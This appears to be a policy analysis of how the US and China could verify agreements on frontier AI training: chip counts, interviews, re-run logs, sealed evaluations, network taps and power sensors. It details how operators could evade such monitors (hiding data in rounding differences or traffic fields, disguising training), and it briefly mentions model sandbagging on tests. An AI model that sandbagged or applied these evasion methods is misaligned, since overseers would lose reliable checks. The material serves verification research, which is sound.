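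*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three complementary approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The Safe AI Forum published the paper, which has American, Chinese and other authors, on 24 November. The known methods can be sorted along these lines by what the other side must rely on: people who observe and ask questions, records that outsiders can test, or devices installed in and around the computers.

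### Oversight: counting chips and questioning people

Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a review for MIRI, describes international teams that visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. The teams learn the number, type and location of the chips, but not what the chips are doing. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative point out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

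That should reassure a company that fears for its model weights, but it also means a count gives only an upper limit on what the chips could have done. It doesn't help a general who worries about targeting, since the inspectors leave knowing the address and floor plan of a building his army may depend on.

A chip could instead report its location. A server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after four milliseconds must have come from within about 400 kilometres. The operator can delay replies, but that only makes the chip seem further away. Several servers can therefore establish a rough position without anyone entering the building. However, anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else, and according to MIRI's *Summary*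 of the review, current chips aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing so.

Both methods cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart would look for the rest by tracking chips from the few factories that make them. They reason that secret data centres may be hard to detect and that several small ones, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, could train a model together. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) analyses only chips built for AI and leaves open whether ordinary graphics chips could also be used to break an agreement.

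Some of this tracking may begin for other reasons. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where exported American chips are, who uses them and for what, all of which could be in place in about a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same checks could help monitor an international agreement. That suggestion would alarm a Chinese official who already suspects that counting chips is a way to enforce an embargo.

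Inspectors can learn things from engineers that they cannot learn by counting. Baker and colleagues propose confidential programmes through which staff can report violations, and interviews in which inspectors look for inconsistencies between different people's answers. These methods need no new technology, but they depend on how many people a violation involves and how loyal those people are. Suppose each person who knows about a secret training run has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that someone reports the run is 87 per cent if 200 people know about it, but only 18 per cent if 20 do. A government would therefore keep the group small, or discourage reports by telling its engineers that the inspectors already knew.

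The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also recommends protecting whistleblowers, and stresses that companies' self-reports can't replace outside checks. But of all the methods, interviews are the hardest to keep from revealing secrets. An engineer explaining a training schedule may mention a new technique, and she can't take it back. The parties could agree on a list of questions about dates, chips and model names. In China, she might still break the state secrets law by answering without permission, and her answers would be much weaker evidence if an intelligence officer sat beside her. Security services would probably resist interviews more than a chip count.

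### Proof: records that outsiders can test

Suppose a Merovian company trains a declared model. Every few hours it saves the model's weights, and it keeps the data and code it used between saves. For each file it computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit of the file. Nobody can reconstruct a file of weights from its hash. The company signs the hashes and sends them to Tarsia, but keeps the files.

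Months later, Tarsia picks some intervals at random. A data centre that both sides trust loads the weights from the start of an interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the weights saved at the end. The company can't swap in new files, because their hashes wouldn't match. If the company had invented the original files, the repeated training should produce different weights. But Baker and colleagues say researchers still need ways to detect data and code designed to fool this test.

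Random checks work well when there are many of them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the example of an operator that falsifies 0.1 per cent of its records. With 3,200 checks, Tarsia would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record, however many records there were. The American inspectors at Votkinsk could open eight missile canisters a year, whereas computers could check thousands of records a day. But if only one record in a million were false, 3,200 checks would have just a 0.3 per cent chance of catching one, so the method works best for violations that take a lot of computing.

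An honest company may also fail to reproduce its own results exactly, because chips round numbers and the final digits depend on the order in which the chips add them. Any check that compares the original and repeated results must therefore allow small differences, and a dishonest company can hide information in those differences.

Cankaya and colleagues estimated that the operator of a data centre that answers customers' questions could smuggle out about 0.1 bits of data with each token, the fragment of a word that a language model produces. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, that would be 40 million bits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer. They add that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published software that makes a leading model's calculations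 repeat exactly, apparently with little loss of speed. Using it could prevent most of this smuggling.

The saved files contain the company's most valuable secrets, so both sides have to trust the place where the checking happens. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford group, proposes a shared data centre that both sides have verified. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, would keep the files at the operator's own site, in rooms with no outside connection. Computers from different makers would repeat the sampled work there, and each side would rely on the computers it had made. Tarsia would receive only an answer in an agreed format. The system is meant to add less than 10 per cent to the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

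Zero-knowledge proofs, which inspired the neutron test for warheads, would make the trusted room unnecessary. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. This may be true of small calculations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules among the mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". Dong's article is more useful as a sign that a check revealing no weights could find supporters in Beijing.

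### Testing a model in a sealed room

Checking that a model passed a test requires both the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions, and neither side will share its part. A developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass, and questions about nuclear weapons may also be classified. An article in Lawfare explains the principle behind a solution, in which one side runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the result, with assurance that the right code ran on the right data.

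Both sides would approve the test software, load the encrypted weights and questions into a secured computer, and let only the result out. A pass or fail reveals less than a detailed score, and a limit on the number of tests would stop an evaluator from studying the model through repeated questions. The hash of the tested weights must also match the hash of the model the company later uses. Otherwise the company could submit a weaker model for testing.

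Running a test in a sealed room doesn't improve the test. MIRI judged in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, among the open problems. An embedded evaluator who can experiment with the model for weeks has a better chance of noticing this than a foreign government that receives only a one-word result, but also learns far more about how the company works.

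### Infrastructure: chips that vouch for themselves

The secured computer in such a test could rely on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware or software about what it has run. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of the software it loads. An outsider can check the signature with the manufacturer's public records. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can also encrypt work in progress so that the owner of the data centre can't read it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this technology usable today on a limited scale for low-sensitivity work.

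Attestation can keep foreign inspectors out of the building and shows them very little, but it depends on the manufacturer and on the key staying secret. A Chinese general would ask whether American intelligence had a copy of Nvidia's keys, and an American general would ask the same about a Chinese chip. Opening a few chips wouldn't settle the matter. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing that found no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can repair a fault of this kind once the chip has left the factory.

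### Watching the cables

Cankaya and colleagues designed a monitor that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, computes hashes of the data passing through, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the data and must later submit whichever parts the verifier picks for checking at a secured facility. Simple optical splitters give each side a copy of the light signal at the points it worries about, so the operator can confirm that the monitor sends out only hashes, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them.

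The operator might still hide messages in details of the traffic, such as the numbers that label a connection. The monitor therefore overwrites these with random numbers, but whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them too. To prevent this, each side secretly commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the monitor combines them. In the simplest version, each side picks 0 or 1, and the result is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. The result is then random as long as at least one side picks at random. The monitor also releases data on a fixed schedule, so the timing carries as little information as possible.

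Nobody had built the device when the paper appeared in 2026. Its designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Even a perfect version would make it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables, but it wouldn't prevent the work. The operator could use the results inside the building, or send a short message by radio or through the power lines, so guards and other sensors would have to watch for that. A security service might object that the flow of hashes shows when the building is busy, unless the device sends them at a constant rate.

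Two companies have begun building parts of such systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network monitoring with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones. This is the builders' own account, and it gives no detection rates.

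Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that might be easier to accept. The operator would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together.

Suppose each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes. A group of chips then needs to send about one megabyte a second. If training required the groups to exchange two terabytes after every step, capping them at that speed would make each exchange take 23 days. Inspectors would have to check the cables, but they wouldn't need to see any code, data or weights. Scher and Thiergart think such a cap needs only minor changes to existing technology. Its main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train models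 with less communication, so a cap that works now could fail later. It also suits only chips that the operator has promised not to use for large training runs.

### Watching the power supply

Training also leaves traces in the electric current a chip draws. After each step, the chip updates the model's weights, which often produces a brief dip in power that doesn't occur when a finished model answers questions. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of one H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their software told training, answering and unrelated work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models that were new to it.

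The researchers then disguised the training in four ways and tested each disguise on software that had seen the other three. For three of the disguises, the software detected training at least 99 per cent of the time. For the fourth, it did so only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, until the researchers added a rule that raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Chips already report their own power use, but the operator controls the software that relays the readings and could fake them. An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem, though someone has to guard it.

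In a test dated 24 November, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded only the permitted work and had a monitor flag anything that looked different, instead of teaching it to recognise disguised training. The full set of recordings, again from one H200, lasted 23.4 hours. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training. On the test day, it also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

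False alarms could still be a problem. The chip was active for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours, which is too short a test to rule out six false alarms an hour while a model is answering questions. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,100 an hour in a data centre with 10,000 chips. Kimpson's model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters, and none of the disguises was adapted to his monitor.

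The monitor's reliability depends on its recording of the permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and will then raise no alarm. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must control how the recording is made, repeat it on different days, and later test the monitor with known training.

A power sensor can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models. A host should therefore ask for the least detailed sensor that still works. Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, so a compromise may be possible like the one at Resende, where Brazil covered only the bearings. But both power experiments measured how well a sensor detects training, so they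 don't show how much a slower sensor would still reveal.

### How much can existing hardware do?

The review by Harack and colleagues is the most optimistic of the three main ones. They think states could already verify some agreements, such as one to pool resources for a common project. States cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues expect this to become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They propose installing special verification hardware in data centres and using the shared data centre to check sensitive work.

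They reach this conclusion under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that small data centres can train large models together, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that the agreement covers this work too. They expect only limited verification of AI in weapons, even after five years of effort.

Baker and colleagues rely less on the chips. They propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. A fully developed layer could verify compliance on its own, so an agreement could survive the failure of one layer. Taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, but the strongest taps would need new hardware beside the chip, and insecure chips might have to be replaced before anyone could rely on their built-in features.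 Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could resist an attack by a state, and they think most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. One exception is a secure processor attached to an existing AI chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. In the meantime, they would rely on physical access to make up for missing technology.

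The reviews therefore disagree more about how quickly engineers can work around today's chips than about the chips themselves. All three conclude that no technical system is ready to check training in a data centre against a hostile state. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviews share contributors. Scher and Miles Brundage both contributed to the Oxford report, and Brundage also co-wrote the RAND paper. The optimistic estimates also assume a serious effort by governments. Two years after MIRI's review, the published power tests cover single chips and the pilots that Amodo describes cover racks, while a frontier data centre can have more than 100,000 chips.

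### Objections that remain

Each method eases some objections and leaves others:

| Method | Objection it eases | Objection or doubt it leaves | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Theft of weights and code | Targeting, and use of the count to enforce an embargo | Ready |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Distrust of foreign devices | Spying and loss of autonomy | Ready where the law allows them |
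| Re-running logged training | Theft, if the room is secure | Distrust of the room | Early pilots |
| Sealed evaluations | Theft of weights or test questions | Whether the test measures the danger | Low-sensitivity work only |
| Attestation by chips | Foreigners on the site | Distrust of the chip's maker | On sale, but not proven against states |
| Network taps | Theft, and distrust of any single chip | Secret work that stays in the building | Designs and early pilots |
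| Limits on connections | Access to code, data or weights | Training that needs little communication | Minor changes needed |
| Power sensors | Access to code, and reliance on the operator's readings | Secrets in the signal | Tested on single chips |

Distrust of the chip's maker affects more methods than the table shows, because a shared data centre and a computer that analyses power sensor readings also need chips. If each side repeats the check on its own hardware, neither has to rely on the other's chips for the answer. But Merovia then has to let a Tarsian computer process its secrets in a sealed room and be confident that nothing gets out. Splitters, guards and a very short answer can make a leak less likely, but they don't rule out a hidden transmitter in the computer.

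People still have to judge what an ambiguous result means. Suppose Tarsia checks a million records a year and accidental hardware faults corrupt one in 100,000. Tarsia will find about ten mismatches a year even if Merovia never cheats. If Tarsia treats each one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it dismisses them all, Merovia can cheat and blame faulty chips.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls this the attribution problem. It proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, to decide whether the cause was error or cheating. Merovia might first have to repeat a calculation on another machine, then let inspectors examine the original. A general who fears espionage will notice that a false alarm could give inspectors more access than an ordinary inspection, and he may suspect Tarsia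 of causing alarms on purpose. Someone also has to make the final decision, and better sensors won't make either side trust that person.

Engineers from both countries could at least measure how often equipment fails when nobody has tampered with it, before anyone has to interpret a failure. Similar joint experiments on nuclear tests in the 1980s changed the American and Soviet governments' views of what their instruments could measure. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers research on verification particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals, and Shih and colleagues discuss how to conduct it so that both sides can trust it. The engineers could use a small published model and an ordinary rack of chips, so neither army would have to reveal anything.

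## A worked example: checking declared AI training runs in the United States and China

Joint experiments could establish how often a monitoring device fails, but negotiators would still have to decide what agreement it should help verify. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a demanding one. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let monitors follow it. An undeclared run of that size would be a violation. The agreement would give each country warning of the other's progress without requiring either to stop training or build weaker models.

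National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large data centres to keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A technical secretariat, governed jointly by the two countries, would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for managed access when it found a discrepancy. The governments would agree in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Daley leaves out other countries for simplicity, though a real agreement would need the help of any state that hosts many chips.

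This example assumes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. It also assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip then performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so finishing a run at the threshold in that time takes about 29,000 chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips would finish the same run in 29 days.

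### When warning is worth more than surprise

Daley assumes that both governments would rather be warned than surprise each other, but says he hasn't established this. The assumption is plausible if both expect development to continue, neither thinks a small lead would last, and a late discovery would force an expensive rush to catch up.

Suppose each country gains 4 from warning of the other side's runs and loses 3 by giving warning of its own. Both then gain 1 by signing. Now suppose the leading country believes that secrecy would raise its chance of a permanent lead by two percentage points, and that such a lead is worth 100. It would then lose 5 by giving warning, so it stays out, while the country behind still wants the agreement. Better monitoring can't solve this, because the leading country isn't worried that its rival will cheat.

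American officials have expressed both kinds of reluctance. Asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice-President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too (AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). Verification could address that doubt. But Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that wants to stay ahead but doesn't expect a permanent lead could still accept an agreement that slows nobody down. If officials in Washington or Beijing come to expect a permanent lead, negotiators should drop this design.

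### Who has to agree, and what they fear

The two presidents could consult their security agencies first, or announce the principle and leave the agencies to work out the details. Early consultation would reveal limits that no later text could get around, but it would also let the agencies block the idea in private. If the presidents announced first, the agencies would have to argue against a public decision. They could still write rules that deprive it of any practical effect, especially if the announcement is vague. The understanding on military AI that Bessent reported from Shenzhen appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is probably safer to ask the agencies one narrow question first, about what a log of chip use would give away, and then announce a written principle.

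The agencies' motives are easier to guess in this example than in general. In September, the NSA and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output, and said the Chinese government probably knew (The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation groundless. An agency that believes it will expect Chinese monitors to steal. Chinese officials have reason to fear that a chip count would help enforce export controls, and both armies will want to hide which data centres work for them.

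Negotiators could exempt military and intelligence sites, or include them and let monitors see only how much chip time they use. The armies are much more likely to consent to an exemption. Without a limit, however, either country could secretly complete a training run at the threshold in 100 days on 29,000 exempt chips. If its exempt sites had at most 5,000 chips in total, the same run would take about 580 days. Including the sites would close this loophole, but monitors could tell when an army is busy even from its total chip time. A capped exemption seems better, provided that each side can use chip deliveries to check that the other stays under the cap.

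### Who inspects

Daley's jointly governed secretariat resembles the agency through which Argentina and Brazil check each other. The alternative is an international secretariat that keeps American and Chinese citizens off its inspection teams. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly excludes citizens of both states when one requests a challenge inspection of the other.

A joint body could start with two governments and a small staff. Each country would have an equal share in the findings and could retaliate if the other obstructed a visit. But a joint body would do little to reassure a general who worries about espionage, because some of its staff would be the rival's engineers. An international team would reassure him more, but it would have to recruit specialists who earn several times as much at AI companies, and other governments would want a share in running it.

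China has some experience of the international option. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that IAEA inspectors work there alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration, both of which sit within Party-led ministries. This cooperation takes place at civilian nuclear sites, so it is weak evidence of how the army would receive foreign inspectors. For a bilateral agreement, a joint secretariat seems the more practical start. It could keep the rival's engineers out of the data centres by having them review only the answers that leave a sealed room.

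### How many checks

Suppose an American company divides the record of its 100-day run into 200 segments of 12 hours, and has falsified some of them to hide work it didn't declare. The secretariat picks segments at random and reruns the training they describe. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the chance of picking at least one false segment as

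P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where n is the number of segments, k the number of false ones and m the number checked. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is therefore the share of possible samples that contain only honest segments.

| Segments checked | 10 of 200 are false | 2 of 200 are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 66% | 19% |
| 30 | 81% | 28% |
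| 60 | 97% | 51% |

These are the chances of picking a false segment, but the inspectors still have to recognise it as false. The agreement should also count a segment that the company can't produce as a failed check. Otherwise the company could claim to have lost the false ones.

The number of checks would become a bargaining issue, much as the number of inspections did in 1963, when Moscow offered three and Washington wanted seven. The company has a legitimate reason to want fewer checks, because each one uses computing. If rerunning a segment takes as much computing as the original, ten checks use 5 per cent as much as the whole run, and 30 use 15 per cent. Inspectors could save computing by rerunning only an hour of each segment, but they might then miss a violation elsewhere in the segment.

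Negotiators could settle on 20 checks, or choose a different number and adjust the penalty to match. A violation worth 4 to the violator is not worth attempting if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is more than 4. With ten checks the penalty must be nearly 10, but with 30 checks a penalty of 5 is enough. A country that dislikes inspections could therefore offer to accept a larger penalty in exchange for fewer checks. The other side would have to believe that the penalty would be imposed, which is harder to establish than how large it needs to be.

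The chance of detection also depends on how much computation a company hides. Ten false segments can hide at most 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold. To hide a full run at the threshold among the records of ten such runs, a company would have to falsify about 200 of 2,000 segments. Thirty random checks would include at least one false segment about 96 per cent of the time.

### Runs that nobody declared

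A run at an undeclared site leaves nothing in the declared logs, so the chance of finding it there is zero even if the secretariat checks all 200 segments. *How to Catch a GPU* separates three tasks: keeping anyone from acquiring chips outside the agreement's control, finding capacity already outside it, and preventing controlled chips from escaping. Sampling logs does none of these, because it shows only whether operators are misusing chips under control.

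The parties could search for the rest by tracking chips from the factory or using their own intelligence services. Factory records can show that 20,000 chips are missing, though not where they are. Satellites and informants can point to a particular building, but the accuser may have to reveal how it knows.

Public information would help with both. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) considered which of 24 IAEA tools could have a counterpart in AI. One of the most feasible was a database of news, company announcements, patents, scientific papers and shipping information, because researchers could build it without asking any government or company. It would not find a well-hidden site, but it could give the secretariat a reason to ask questions without exposing anyone's spies.

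### Domestic law and refusal

The United States could ratify a treaty, or Congress could pass an ordinary law to carry out an agreement between the presidents. A treaty would signal a stronger commitment but is harder to ratify. An ordinary law could put the same duties on laboratories and cloud providers, but a later Congress could repeal it. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Guo Shan, a research economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises. Some members of the new majority may want to go much further than he does. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

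China could pass a new law or use the powers its regulators already have. According to The Indian Express, those powers apply only when a company offers its model to the public, so they would probably not cover a training run for internal or military use. A new law could also protect the monitors and the engineers who answer their questions. An ordinary law written for this purpose looks like the better choice in both countries, and each could make its law conditional on the other's.

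If a host refuses access, consequences could follow automatically or the governments could decide case by case. One reason to prefer the automatic rule is that a training run could be finished while the governments are still deciding. A run at the threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips that delays monitors for five days, as a host can under the chemical weapons rules, accumulates 12 million unexplained chip-hours, about a sixth of a run. In 30 days, about as long as it took to settle the dispute over the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk, it accumulates 72 million, enough for a whole run.

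Daley notes that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He wants attestation during training, a fast challenge procedure, and consequences that grow in steps, such as extra inspections and then a suspension of market access. The parties could make the first step automatic and decide later steps case by case, which would make it easier to forgive an honest fault. After three days without access, for example, the secretariat would count all of the site's chip time as undeclared until the host explained it.

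### The feedback loop

Daley's central claim is that these familiar difficulties make one another worse. Suppose China fears that monitors will learn how its laboratories schedule their work, so it allows only ten checks and removes the times from the logs. The United States then has a 41 per cent chance of picking at least one of ten false segments. Senators who dislike the agreement point to the 59 per cent chance of missing all ten, and Washington asks for 30 checks with the times restored. Chinese security officials see that Washington wants the very information they were protecting, and they restrict access further.

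Better analysis of the data can increase the security risk of sharing it, as Vaynman expected of AI used for monitoring. A system that finds more violations in the same logs may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could redirect those chips to military use.

According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), inspectors who only read a data centre's power use and check the number format of its declared calculations can't exclude every kind of covert work. They can reduce the doubt by observing more of the declared work or by rerunning it on their own hardware. The paper calls this series of checks a capability ladder, and each further check requires more from the operator.

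The loop isn't inevitable, however. Reciprocity can limit demands for access, a point Daley pays little attention to. An American senator who demands 30 checks in China has to accept 30 in California. Similar reasoning led the United States to abandon its own proposal for "anytime, anywhere" inspections in the 1980s. But reciprocity limits demands only if the people who make them also hear from those who would have to grant access in return. Better science can also reduce demands, as seismology did in the early 1960s.

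### Do the remedies slow it?

Daley's first remedy, which he calls filterability, extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control to a whole agreement. Monitoring equipment should reveal only whether a state is complying, and the host should be able to check that it reveals nothing else. If each check produces only a yes or a no, going from ten checks to 30 reveals at most 20 more bits of information. That is far too little to describe a training method, whereas 20 unfiltered logs might contain most of it. China could then allow more checks without giving away much more information.

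This holds only while the answers are yes. A failed check leads to questions and possibly a visit, which reveal much more. A hidden transmitter would defeat the filter. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but acknowledges that nobody has shown that this works across a whole agreement against a hostile state. The filter also cannot stop intelligence services from combining the answers with satellite images.

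His second remedy is to test doubts before politicians use them. In the debate over a nuclear test ban, opponents correctly pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion, but they could assume the easiest possible geology and ignore the other traces that digging would leave. An opponent of a computing threshold could similarly say that a country might spread a training run over 20 small sites. A panel that both sides trust would try this, then report how much it slowed training and how often monitors detected it, with a range of uncertainty.

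*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification can also guide evaders, so the panel would have to keep some methods secret. Senators would then have to trust conclusions they couldn't check. The evidence might persuade someone undecided, but not someone who opposed any agreement.

Filtering therefore addresses the loop in which checks leak secrets, but testing helps less where politicians decide how much doubt to accept. Daley wants every new demand for access to rest on tested evidence, and the parties could write that requirement into the agreement. For example, they might allow the number of checks to change only once a year, after a joint test. That rule could still fail if training methods changed faster than the tests.

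### Less and more demanding designs

Governments that can't agree on monitored declarations could choose something easier, and those that consider warning insufficient could attempt more. The designs would probably fail in different ways:

| Design | How it could fail | First sign |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | One side stops answering during an unrelated dispute | A routine test message gets no reply |
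| Parallel national audits | Auditors approve what their government wants approved | Results arrive late or stop |
| Joint technical trials | The results never reach the negotiators | A government blocks publication of a failed test |
| Monitored declarations | Demands for access grow faster than trust | One side reopens the number of checks without new evidence |
| An IAEA-like agency | States no longer need the benefits it offers | Members buy chips elsewhere or delay their inventories |
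| A treaty to halt superintelligence | Small hidden groups of chips are enough to break it | Governments can't locate all the chips that makers have sold |

Incident notices are the least demanding measure. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel between civilian agencies that would carry only technical facts about incidents such as malfunctions and stolen models. They want officials to use it routinely between emergencies, because earlier links have failed when relations were bad. Calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001. The link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is too slow for a fast-moving cyberattack.

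Parallel audits, in which each government checks its own companies and sends the other a summary, would keep foreigners out of the laboratories. But an auditor that depends on its government can't easily report embarrassing findings. The reported pause in CAISI's publications may be an early sign of this. Exchanging the test methods as well as the results would at least let each side judge how strict the other's auditor was meant to be.

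An agency modelled on the IAEA would extend the checking to many countries. Belfield proposes building it in phases, starting with tests of frontier models and a network of national institutes. Trial inspections of data centres would begin only in the fifth phase. A companion agreement would let states import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their domestic rules. This is more practical than it sounds because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies.

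The reward works only for countries that want those chips. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, the agency would have little to offer the country whose membership matters most after America's. Krawec also rates the feasibility of compulsory hardware inventories as low, because they require a central body that can demand them. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by companies as more feasible, but companies can leave out whatever they choose.

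The most demanding proposal is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A council led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips and bring them under supervision. The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer and allow members to disrupt forbidden projects if sanctions and other pressure failed.

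At the speed assumed above, a run at the upper limit needs only about 290 chips for 100 days, and one at the lower limit needs three. *DeepSeek-R1*, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would forbid training it again. Small runs are also much harder to find. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in a forbidden run is

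H / (a × T × C)

where H is the size of the run, a the number of operations a chip performs per day, T the length of the run in days and C the number of chips in the country. If a country has a million chips, inspectors have to examine about 100 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding one that took part in a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. For a run of 10²⁴, they have to examine about 10,400.

Missing chips also matter more under low limits. If governments located 99.9 per cent of 10 million chips sold, the 10,000 still missing would need 289 days for one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP but could complete 34 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. They accept that the treaty would give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets, and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. The treaty has one advantage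 over an exchange of warnings, which is that a government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone has no reason to want a lasting lead in building it.

Joint technical trials could prepare for any of these designs, and they are the best first step because they need the least agreement about the final aim. The main precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test-ban treaty's verification system. Daley considers it an imperfect model because two decades is too long for AI and the group worked within an established system of arms control. He suggests short cycles that could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises. A faster precedent, which Amodo also cites, is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the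 other's test site.

A first trial could use a published model and one rack of H200 chips in each country. Each team would falsify some of its 200 log segments, and the other would try to find the falsified segments with 10 checks and then with 30. A separate group would try to reconstruct the training method from the answers alone. After a few months both governments would know how often the checks failed, how many false alarms they raised and how much they revealed about the training method. Harack and colleagues expect early research of this kind to lower the cost of later verification and reduce the security concerns about it.

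Even willing participants may not get that far. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier this year to stress-test each other's public models, and those companies share a country and a legal system. American and Chinese engineers would also need export licences, visas and permission to publish, which any agency able to block a full agreement could delay. A refusal at this stage would still be informative, because the trial would involve no secret model or military site.
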